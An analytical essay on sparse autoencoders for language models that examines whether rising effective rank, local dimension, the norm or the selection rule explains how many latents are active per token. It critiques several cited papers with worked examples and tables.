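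The carried count must rise with position, because the state is empty at the start of each sequence and the first token can add only its own latents. The published curve plots the average count against training time rather than token position, so it doesn't show how quickly the count rises within a sequence. Most of the carried values also seem to matter little. When the decoder could use only 20 values per token, its reconstructions were about as good as those of the ordinary autoencoders.

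Adding a memory did not improve reconstruction. The Persistent SAE explained 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK, despite selecting slightly more latents per token. If repeated content took up many latents in ordinary autoencoders, a memory should have improved reconstruction at the same budget, so this is weak evidence that repetition takes up few. However, the memory has limitations. A slow latent adds only a small fraction of each new value, so it needs many tokens to reach full strength. The researchers also suspect that slow latents keep becoming active on later tokens because the language model's activations still contain the earlier context. Such latents count again each time, as they do in an ordinary autoencoder.

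The temporal method of Lubana and colleagues separates old content from new more directly. An attention module predicts part of the current activation from earlier ones, and a sparse code represents the rest. In the version that *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tested, TopK fixed the number of active latents in the sparse code at 20. A threshold rule would let this number vary by position, which would indicate whether later tokens add more new content or mainly repeat what came before.

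*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages the model's activations over a whole message before encoding them, which avoids counting the same latent again at each token. Its autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct use BatchTopK with $k = 128$, so a 100-token reply has about 128 active latents. A per-token autoencoder with the same $k$ would have about 12,800 latent activations, many of them from the same latents at different tokens. The average represents content that lasts through the reply but loses the order of the tokens, so it cannot show where a latent became active.

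## Whether a rising dimension of activations implies more active latents

A rise in the dimension of activations does not by itself mean that later tokens need more active latents. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues argue that it does, and that standard autoencoders therefore fit later tokens badly. Their argument has four steps:

1. Activations at later positions have a higher intrinsic dimension, meaning that they vary in more independent directions.
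2. Intrinsic dimension approximates the number of concepts in an activation, and an autoencoder should use about one latent per concept.
3. Standard autoencoders assume that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position.
4. Standard autoencoders therefore use too few latents on later tokens and lose some of the content.

The evidence for the first step is an estimate of dimension, not a count of active latents. The second step equates the variety within a set of activations with the content of each activation. The third step is true of the training penalty, but most selection rules still allow the number of active latents to change with position.

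### Measuring dimension at each position

Lubana and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B on texts from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. They compared activations from many texts at the same position, so the dimension at position 100 reflects how much activations at the hundredth token differ between texts. The dimension rises steadily with position in both models, but they do not give the size of the rise in the text. In the 2026 conference version, they also plot the dimension for three layers of each model and for short stories and program code.

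As a control, they shuffled the positions within each text and repeated the calculation. The dimension then stayed nearly constant, as expected, because every position held a random sample of tokens from the whole text. This makes it unlikely that the original rise is sampling noise, but it doesn't explain the rise. Later tokens might contain more concepts, or the texts might become less alike as they go on.

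The level of the shuffled curve is also hard to interpret. If the activations at one position used 10 directions and those at another used 10 different ones, the shuffled activations would have a dimension of 20, twice that of either position.

The method description does not specify whether the researchers dropped the BOS token. If they kept it, any two activations at the first position would be identical and the dimension there would be exactly 1. The token could not explain a rise that continues over later positions, since the dimension is measured separately at each position. It would also barely affect the control, because in texts of 500 tokens only one shuffled pair in 250,000 would consist of two BOS tokens.

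### From pairwise similarity to effective rank

Lubana and colleagues first tried established measures of intrinsic dimension, but some took too much computation and others levelled off. They then defined their own. At each position, they scale the activations $x_1, \dots, x_M$ from $M$ texts to length 1, so that the inner product of two activations is their cosine. The estimate is the inverse of the mean squared cosine over all pairs:

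$$\hat{d} = \left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}(x_i \cdot x_j)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the estimate is 4. If every pair has a cosine of 0.1, it is 100.

To see why this counts directions, let $C = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ be the average of the products of an activation with itself. For two independently chosen activations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(x \cdot x')^2] = \text{tr}(C^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2,$$

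where the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the share of the total squared length that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. These shares add up to 1. If $k$ directions have equal shares, the sum is $k \times (1/k)^2 = 1/k$, and its inverse is $k$. If one direction has nearly everything, the inverse is close to 1. This quantity is the effective rank.

Because the activations are scaled to length 1, longer activations at later positions cannot directly produce the rise in dimension, although they can raise the number of active latents in an autoencoder with a threshold.

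### Variety across texts and latents on one token

The effective rank describes a set of activations, while the active-latent count describes a single one. Two simple cases show how far apart they can be. If each activation uses one of 100 perpendicular directions, and all 100 are equally common, the effective rank is 100 but each token has one active latent. If every activation uses the same 20 directions with the same coefficients, all the activations are identical. The effective rank is then 1, although each activation is a sum of 20 parts. (A trained autoencoder might learn a single latent for this constant vector, as it can for a BOS token.)

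The two numbers can also agree, although neither determines the other in general. For example, if every activation uses the same 20 directions with random signs, the effective rank and the count are both 20.

Lubana and colleagues justify their measure with a model in which each activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular dictionary directions. If the weights are uncorrelated, the effective rank is approximately

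$$\frac{1}{\sum_i e_i^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the average squared weight of direction $i$. But $e_i$ is an average over texts, so even in this model the formula gives the number of directions in use across all texts. It does not give the number in use on one token.

The assumption of uncorrelated weights causes a further problem. In this formula, the average product of two different weights has to be close to zero, which usually requires positive and negative values to cancel. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are never negative. Suppose a dictionary has $N = 1{,}000$ perpendicular latents, and each token activates $n$ of them at random with equal values. The mean squared cosine is then

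$$\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^2 + \frac{(1 - n/N)^2}{N-1}.$$

The last column of the table gives the effective rank after subtracting the average activation.

| Active latents per token | Effective rank | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 10 | 925 | 999 |
| 50 | 294 | 999 |
| 200 | 25 | 999 |

Here the effective rank falls as the number of active latents rises, because two tokens with many active latents are likely to share some, and each shared latent makes their activations more similar. Subtracting the average activation removes this effect, but the effective rank is then the same for any number of active latents.

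The temporal autoencoder that Lubana and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, for example, has a predictive code that an attention module computes from earlier tokens. This code has an effective rank of only about 20 to 30, but its average number of non-zero latents is about a hundred times as high. Lubana and colleagues caution that the number of non-zero latents may not reflect how many directions a code uses. These ranks describe the latent values rather than the model's activations, but they show that the number of non-zero latents can be far higher than the rank.

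The effective rank is also different from the local dimension, on which the paper's theorem about changes in the support depends.

### The effect of the average activation

The formula measures directions from zero rather than from the average activation, so a component shared by all texts at a position makes every pair of activations more similar and lowers the estimate. Lubana and colleagues describe subtracting the average for a separate analysis, but not for this one.

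The size of this effect has a simple limit. Let $\mu$ be the average activation at a position, and let $m = \|\mu\|^2$ be its share of the squared length. The average cosine between two independently chosen activations is $\mu \cdot \mu = m$. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(x \cdot x')^2] \geq m^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad d \leq \frac{1}{m^2}.$$

If the shared component makes up half of the squared length, the effective rank cannot exceed 4, however varied the rest of the activation is. At a share of 0.3 the limit is about 11, and at 0.1 it is 100.

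A shrinking average could therefore raise the effective rank without changing the number of active latents. As an invented example, suppose every activation has two equally strong active latents, one for the current word and one for the topic, and there are 100 equally common words. Early in a text the topic is still unclear, so the same "topic unknown" latent is active in every text. Later, each text has one of 100 equally common topics. The effective rank rises from about 4 to about 198, although every token has two active latents throughout. Real texts may well diverge like this, because many start with similar phrases and then turn to different subjects.

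Attention sinks could have a similar effect in the first few positions. If a share $q$ of the tokens at a position have massive activations that point in nearly the same direction, pairs of such tokens alone contribute about $q^2$ to the mean squared cosine. If one text in five has such a token at that position, the effective rank cannot be much above 25, and it would rise if these tokens became rarer later in the text.

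The plots in the conference version leave it unclear how large the average is. Lubana and colleagues plot the measure for Gemma 2 2B on web text more than once, with an axis from 90 to 120 in one plot and from 4 to 9 in another. A value of 90 is possible only if the average accounts for at most about a tenth of the squared length, whereas a value of 9 is possible with a share of up to a third. Subtracting the average in only one case could cause such a gap, but this is a guess, and the captions do not explain it. The second plot appears next to another quantity labelled "effective rank", with an axis in the hundreds, so the paper seems to use the term for two different measures.

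Researchers could resolve this by reporting $m$ at each position and recalculating the effective rank after subtracting that position's average. If the rise in effective rank disappeared, it would have come from the shared component. If it remained, the texts would differ in more directions at later positions, but the number of latents active on each token would still be unknown.

### The same penalty but different counts

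The third step of the argument comes from a statistical reading of autoencoder training. On this reading, the reconstruction error measures how well the latents explain the activations, and the sparsity penalty acts as a prior, an assumption about the latents before seeing any activation. Lubana and colleagues write this prior, in simplified form, as

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)},$$

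where $z_t$ is the list of latent values at position $t$, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. The total penalty is a sum over tokens and does not depend on their positions. The prior therefore treats each token's latents as an independent draw from one distribution, and the same is true of their number.

This is a fair description of the penalty, but a prior alone does not determine the number of active latents, because the encoder's output also depends on the activation. Only TopK fixes the number for every token. With BatchTopK and $k = 64$, for example, a batch with equal numbers of early and late tokens could have 40 active latents on each early token and 88 on each late one.

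Lubana and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their appendix. In their derivation, BatchTopK fixes only the average count, and JumpReLU does not fix even that. Yet they conclude that standard autoencoders assume a number of concepts that "remains approximately constant over time". This does not follow, even if the prior is the same at every position. If every token had either 20 or 200 active latents with equal probability, the count would have the same distribution at every position but would vary widely between tokens.

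In the conference version, Lubana and colleagues also plot the number of active latents by position for all four selection rules in both models, though they give no values in the text. These plots are more direct evidence on this question than the dimension estimate.

### Whether the assumption harms reconstruction

In a NeurIPS paper, Lubana and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations less well at later token positions. This agrees with the rising errors in Gemma Scope and GPT-2 small. A fixed number of active latents cannot explain the rise in Gemma Scope, because its autoencoders use JumpReLU, which lets that number vary.

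If assuming a constant number of active latents were the main limitation, letting that number vary should noticeably improve reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues trained several autoencoders on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The table shows their normalized reconstruction error, where 0 is perfect.

| Text | TopK | BatchTopK | Temporal autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.139 |
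| Web text | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Code | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.152 |

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary, but its error is only 2% to 4% lower than TopK's. The temporal autoencoder has no limit on the number of latents in its predictive code, yet it clearly outperforms BatchTopK only on stories. These results are averages over all positions, so a loss on earlier tokens could hide an improvement on later ones. Still, they give little reason to think that assuming a constant count increases error much overall.

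Lubana and colleagues' best reply would be that a wrong prior can distort the result without fully determining it. Even with JumpReLU, the count would understate the number of concepts in a later activation if many of them were too weak to activate a latent. But to make this reply, they would have to assume that later activations do contain more concepts, which is what the effective rank was supposed to show.

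They can also answer that their main concern is the structure that the latents lose, not reconstruction error. They separated the activations from stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, then compared each with the latents on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. On the slow part, the predictive code scored 0.75, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37. On the fast part, the ordinary autoencoders scored 0.54. So ordinary latents reflect lasting content less well than the predictive code does, regardless of their number.

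Another result supports the claim that tokens are not independent. In a 500-token context, the activations of earlier tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Lubana and colleagues did subtract the average for this analysis, so a shared component cannot explain the figure. The number of directions alone cannot explain it either, since 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would account for only about 22% of the variance. Later activations clearly reuse earlier content, but this alone does not show that the number of active latents rises.

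No one seems to have independently replicated or critiqued the dimension measurement. A useful follow-up would separate the effect of text variety from that of context length. It could compare tokens at position 500 in texts on one narrow subject with tokens at position 20 in a broad mix of texts, matching the two sets on effective rank, norm and word frequency. If an autoencoder with a threshold still had more active latents at position 500, the longer context would be raising the count in a way that effective rank does not capture.

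## What a count says about the geometry around one activation

Local dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary near a single activation, so unlike effective rank, it describes the geometry around that one activation. It never sets a maximum for the number of active latents, and it sets a minimum only where the same latents exactly reconstruct every activation in a neighbourhood.

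### A minimum but no maximum

Suppose the same $n$ latents are active on every activation in a small neighbourhood, and the reconstruction is exact. Every activation there then has the form

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j,$$

where $S$ is the shared support and $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. Only the $n$ values $f_j(x)$ can change, so the activations lie in a flat space of at most $n$ dimensions. A smooth surface of dimension $m$ does not fit into a flat space with fewer than $m$ dimensions, so $m \leq n$. If 12 latents are active throughout the neighbourhood, the local dimension is at most 12.

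The number of active latents can be far higher than the local dimension. A single repeated point, such as a BOS activation, has dimension 0, but any number of latents can add up to it.

The minimum is also weaker in practice because reconstructions are never exact. If activations vary strongly in three directions and only slightly in twenty others, three latents already give a small error. The minimum therefore covers only the directions in which activations vary by more than the autoencoder's error.

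### Four counts for one circle

A circle has dimension 1 everywhere, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards. Language models contain shapes of this kind. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that the days of the week form a cycle in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Four small autoencoders can represent a circle of radius 1 around the origin:

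| Autoencoder | Active latents | Largest error | Regions with their own support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 latents at right angles, ReLU | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 latents with offsets, ReLU | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 64 evenly spaced latents, best one kept | 1 | 4.9% of the radius | 64 |
| 64 evenly spaced latents, ReLU | 31 or 32 | 0 after rescaling | 64 |

With four latents at right angles, one horizontal and one vertical latent are active, and their values are the point's coordinates without the signs. Only one latent is active at the four points that lie exactly along a latent's direction. With offsets, two latents are enough. The encoder adds 2 to each coordinate to keep both values positive, and the decoder subtracts 2.

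Sixty-four evenly spaced latents are 5.6° apart, so every point is within 2.8° of one of them. If the encoder keeps only that latent, the error is at most $\sin 2.8^\circ \approx 0.049$.

With a plain ReLU, every latent within 90° of the point is active. This is half the dictionary, or 32 latents, unless the point lies exactly along a latent's direction, in which case 31 are active. The latents form 32 opposite pairs, $d$ and $-d$, and each pair contributes $(x \cdot d)\,d$ to the reconstruction. These contributions add up to $16x$, so dividing by 16 gives the point exactly.

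The usual ReLU penalty, the sum of the latents' values, does not distinguish the two exact solutions without offsets. It averages 1.27 around the circle for both the four latents and the 64 rescaled ones, although 2 latents are active in the first case and about 32 in the second. The sum is close to 1 when a single well-aligned latent is active, which helps explain a result in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). There, ReLU autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents learned to reconstruct a circle, and they could slightly lower their total loss by covering it with latents that each responded to a smaller part.

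Bhalla and colleagues call these solutions "capture", "shattering" and "dilution". In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole shape. In shattering, each latent responds only to a small part of the shape, and in dilution, many redundant latents are active at each point. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 latents on sums of known shapes in 128 dimensions. As they raised the number of active latents, the autoencoders went from shattering to capture, which worked best at about four active latents, and then to dilution. The shapes stayed the same, so the count reflected the designer's setting rather than the shapes' dimension.

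They also prove that low error leads to capture under certain conditions. If the shape spans $k$ dimensions, $k$ of the decoder directions must span the same space, and the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$. For example, a dictionary of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would contain pairs with a cosine of about 0.12, so it would meet the cosine condition only up to $k = 4$. The proof also assumes an ideal sparse encoder, whereas a trained encoder computes its scores in a single step.

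### Why nearby activations may have different supports

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues apply the dimension argument to autoencoders with too few active latents. Suppose activations lie on a smooth surface of dimension $m$, and the autoencoder has $K$ active latents on every token. Their proposition is that if $K$ is too small and the error is low, two activations in some neighbourhood must have different sets of active latents, which they call support switching.

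The proof in their appendix assumes $K < m$ and works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that every activation in the neighbourhood has the same support.
2. The decoder is linear, so all the reconstructions lie in a flat space of $K$ dimensions.
3. The activations vary in $m$ dimensions, which is more than $K$, so the reconstructions miss at least one direction of variation.
4. The error is therefore high, which contradicts the assumption of low error.

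The weak point is the step from a missing direction to a high error, because Lubana and colleagues do not specify how low the error must be. If activations fill a flat ball of dimension $m$ and radius $r$ evenly, the best fixed support of $K$ latents (leaving aside the position of the ball) has a mean squared error of

$$\frac{m-K}{m+2}\, r^2.$$

With $m = 10$ and $K = 8$, this is $r^2/6$. The autoencoders that Lubana and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had a normalized error of about 0.15. If this is a share of the activation's squared length, a fixed support would exceed it only for $r$ above 0.95, which is nearly the length of the activation and too large for the region to count as a neighbourhood. If the dimension were 100 instead of 10, this threshold would be about 0.41. The proposition therefore matters in practice only if the dimension is far above the budget or the error is much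 lower than in current autoencoders.

The main text of the paper states the proposition for $K \leq m$, but the proof does not cover $K = m$. For example, a line segment from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 2)$ has dimension 1, so $K = m$ if one latent is active. With a decoder offset of $(3, 0)$, a single latent that points upwards reproduces every point on the segment. The support never changes, so the proposition fails.

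Without an offset, one latent can only produce points on a single ray from the origin, and the segment crosses many rays. Reconstructing it exactly takes either the same two latents for every point or a different latent for each point. A segment that lies along one ray from the origin, such as the one from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$, still needs only one latent.

A trained decoder has an offset, but all tokens share it, so it cannot suit every neighbourhood. Most neighbourhoods should therefore behave like the segment without an offset and need $m + 1$ latents, except where activations also vary in their distance from the offset. Curvature can also require extra latents. An arc of a circle has dimension 1 but does not fit on a line, so reconstructing it exactly with a fixed support takes two latents even with an offset.

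Support switching also doesn't imply a small budget. About 32 of the 64 ReLU latents on the circle are active at once, and the local dimension is 1, yet the support changes 64 times around the circle.

### Evidence that the dimension differs between tokens

Local dimension can explain differences in the count only if it differs between tokens. The most detailed tests of this concern input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these vectors lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere.

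For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$. In $d$ dimensions this count grows roughly as $r^d$, so doubling the distance multiplies the count by four in two dimensions and by eight in three. When the count is plotted against distance on logarithmic axes, the slope is the dimension. A manifold has a constant slope over short distances, so a significant change in slope there is evidence against a manifold. They also tested for a fiber bundle, a looser structure whose slope may fall with distance but not rise.

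| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fiber bundle (smaller, larger radius) | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand, and the significance level was also one in a thousand. Without a correction for the number of tests, chance could produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral. Robinson and colleagues corrected the smallest p-values they report for multiple testing, but it is unclear whether they also corrected the counts of rejections. The smallest p-values, between $5 \times 10^{-9}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$, are too low to be chance in either case. Each model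 therefore seems to have at least one irregular token, but how many is uncertain.

The spread of the estimates is more relevant to counts. The middle half of GPT-2's tokens have dimensions between 8 and 32 at the larger radius, and between 20 and 531 at the smaller one, so the same token can have very different dimensions at different distances. Llemma's median at the smaller radius is 4,096, the full width of its embeddings, which is not very informative about local structure.

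Robinson and colleagues conclude that the embeddings do not form a manifold, because their local dimension varies. One alternative is a stratified space, a shape made by joining pieces of different dimension, such as a line attached to a surface. The tests cannot identify what shape the embeddings form instead, and a manifold with very high curvature could also fail them. A follow-up, *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), describes the embeddings of one model with 32,016 tokens as a stratified manifold whose pieces have at most 14 dimensions.

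### From embeddings to contextual activations

Most sparse autoencoders encode activations from later layers, which depend on the earlier text. The neighbours of such an activation may be the same word in other sentences, whereas those of an input embedding are other vocabulary items, so the local dimension may be quite different from that around an input embedding.

Robinson and colleagues argue that context does not reliably remove irregularities. They reason that if the set of embeddings is not a manifold, the set of token sequences can be a manifold for at most every other sequence length. This relies on a lemma that if the product of a manifold and another space is a manifold, the other space must be a manifold too. The lemma is false in general, because R. H. Bing's "dogbone space" is not a manifold but its product with a line is. The lemma holds for simple joins, such as a line attached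 to a surface.

They also prove that irregularities can persist into the output of a generic transformer if the output is long enough and the dimension is less than half the embedding width. For GPT-2, half the width is 384, so the larger-radius dimension of 14 meets the dimension condition but the smaller-radius dimension of 389 does not. The theorem concerns outputs over many tokens, so it does not give the local dimension of one token's activation at a middle layer.

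Dimension estimates are more regular for contextual activations. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the dimension at each layer of six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. One of its two estimators gives inflated values for the input embeddings, but the estimates are well behaved from layer 1 onward. Each model's highest value is about 19 to 22.

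These figures come from the TwoNN method, which compares each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, the average of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is about $1/d$, so an average of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. If 20 is roughly right, an autoencoder with 32 active latents has more active latents than there are dimensions, and the support-switching proposition does not apply. However, TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions when data are scarce, and an estimate for a whole layer can hide differences between tokens.

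In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate (2025) looked for such differences in the last layer, using 500 texts from each of six sources. They found that texts from similar sources tended to fall into the same group, and that the groups had different dimensions. They fixed the number of groups at five in advance, so the result is evidence that dimension varies, but not for a particular division into pieces. They also measured dimension as the number of directions needed to explain 75% of a group's variance, and curvature can raise that number without changing the local dimension.

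### Whether counts follow the dimension

No published study seems to compare local dimension with the active-latent count token by token. *Less is More* (2025) estimates dimension around individual tokens but uses the estimates to compare language models before and after fine-tuning. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders but correlates the strength of individual latents with the dimension of whole texts. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) argues that the number of active latents can grow or shrink with the complexity of the manifold around each sample, but this argument doesn't establish that the number does so on text.

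The closest test is in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which used five artificial clusters of points with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had similar total variance, which limits the norm's influence on the count. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the average count was higher for higher-dimensional clusters, though to different extents. With TopK, the count stayed the same and the reconstruction error rose instead. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was higher than the cluster's dimension.

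An ideal dictionary would need fewer latents. With one latent for each direction and another for its opposite, it would explain about 80% of the variance in a high-dimensional cluster of this kind using only the largest third of each point's coordinates. The count therefore depends on the dictionary even when the dimension is known. Hindupur and colleagues also designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose count almost equalled the dimension, but only with particular settings.

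They also trained a small two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English grammar. Different parts of speech had different dimensions, and TopK needed different values of $k$ to bring the error for each below 5%. This evidence comes from contextual activations, but it describes parts of speech as a whole rather than single tokens, and the language is much simpler than English.

Li and Sarwate's results allow a rough comparison on ordinary text. Their model combines seven small dictionaries that use between 8 and 32 active units and learns how much weight to give each. The table shows the dimension of each group of texts, followed by the weighted average number of active units.

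| Group | RoBERTa | Llama-3.2-1B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15; 20.7 | 2; 18.4 | 4; 21.0 |
| 1 | 11; 20.2 | 16; 18.6 | 9; 17.0 |
| 2 | 10; 19.7 | 4; 11.7 | 3; 21.3 |
| 3 | 13; 20.5 | 16; 19.1 | 12; 20.4 |
| 4 | 5; 19.5 | 13; 17.1 | 8; 22.9 |

The correlation between the dimension and the number of active units is 0.94 for RoBERTa, 0.52 for Llama and −0.31 for the DeepSeek model. Each correlation is based on only five groups, so none is reliable. In RoBERTa, the dimension triples from the lowest group to the highest, but the number of active units rises by only 6%. Equal weights for all seven dictionaries would give an average of 20 active units, so RoBERTa's values may mostly reflect weights that don't clearly favor any one dictionary.

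A higher dimension may also increase the error instead of the count. If each activation has one active latent that covers a small patch of an $m$-dimensional surface, the error falls roughly as $n^{-1/m}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Doubling the number of latents halves the error on a circle, but reduces it by only about 3% on a 20-dimensional surface.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, found the same tendency in autoencoders trained on 150 artificial surfaces. Dimension determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary widened, and curvature determined how much error remained at the greatest width. In 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, the geometry of a layer also predicted how much its error fell with width. These results concern errors and whole layers, but they suggest that researchers comparing dimension with the count should match tokens on reconstruction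 error.

### How the average count shapes the latents

The blending of correlated features that *Sparse but Wrong* found at a low average count follows from the training loss. Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, each have length 1 when present, and B is present on 80% of the tokens with A. If only one latent can be active on these tokens and it represents A alone, the average squared error is 0.8. If its decoder direction also includes a share $c$ of B, the error is

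$$0.8\,(1-c)^2 + 0.2\,c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.8$, where it is 0.16. The mixed latent is therefore better for reconstruction, although it adds part of B to tokens where B is absent. The count is 1, while the average number of features present is 1.8.

*Sparse but Wrong* tested this on artificial data with five features, two of them present on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. The researchers started an autoencoder from the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. The latents for the other four features each mixed in part of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, they mixed in a negative part. Since the autoencoder started from the correct solution, the mixture must have had a lower training loss.

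In a larger test with 50 features and an average of 11 present, an autoencoder limited to 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary with the same limit had an error of 4.88. A smaller shortfall had the same effect in the forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*. About five features were present on average, and with four active latents the mixed dictionary had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct one. When the average number of active latents was too high, the latents also became mixed, but without this systematic pattern.

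The right average number of active latents for a language model is unknown because no one has a list of the model's true features. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates this average from how strongly activations point along decoder directions that should be irrelevant to them. If latents are clean, these values should be close to zero. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, they rose sharply when the average fell below about 200 active latents. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best near 200. Many public autoencoders have averages below 100, which may be too low.

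The number of latents in the dictionary can also change the count. In the comments on the forum post, its author explains that an autoencoder with too many latents may learn latents for combinations, such as "red triangle" in addition to "red" and "triangle". A red triangle then needs one active latent instead of two, although the activation is the same.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to the gap in average count between two groups of tokens if a given explanation is correct. In the rescaling test, researchers give every activation the same norm and retrain the autoencoder.

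| Cause of the gap | Same norm for all activations | Another random seed | Another dictionary width | Nearby activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Shrinks or disappears | Stays | Mostly stays | Longer activations have higher counts |
| Selection rule | May stay, but depends on the threshold or $k$ | Stays | Stays if the rule and average count do | Counts jump where scores cross the threshold |
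| Dictionary | Changes about as much as between seeds | May change | Often changes | Counts change at borders that differ between dictionaries |
| Local dimension | Stays | Stays | Order of the groups stays, though counts may shift | Neighbours vary in more directions where counts are higher |

These tests cannot fully separate the effect of the norm from that of the selection rule, because the norm changes the count only through the rule. Training autoencoders with several rules at the same average count would help. TopK makes the count nearly constant, so comparisons under that rule would have to use differences in reconstruction error instead.

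A gap that persists across seeds could still come from the dictionary. The mixing in *Sparse but Wrong* follows correlations in the data, so it should recur in every training run with the same average count. Varying that average would be a better test. Conversely, a change in which latents are active does not rule out geometry. Bhalla and colleagues point out that different sets of latents can represent the same shape equally well. For example, rotating all 64 latents on the circle by 2° changes which latents are active but leaves the typical count at 32.

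Rescaling should also lower the local dimension by at most one, because it removes only variation in length. If a gap of 40 latents disappeared after rescaling, it would be hard to attribute that gap to a difference in dimension.

The most direct test would be to collect the same word in many similar sentences, select the activations closest to a given one, and measure how many directions the activations and the latents' values each vary in. On the circle with 64 ReLU latents, about 32 latents are active, but over a short arc their values all change together along a single direction. If a token had 80 active latents but its nearby activations varied in only ten directions, something other than local dimension would explain most of its count. Adding random noise to one activation would not be a substitute, because noise moves it in every direction of the space, regardless of the local dimension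 of real activations.
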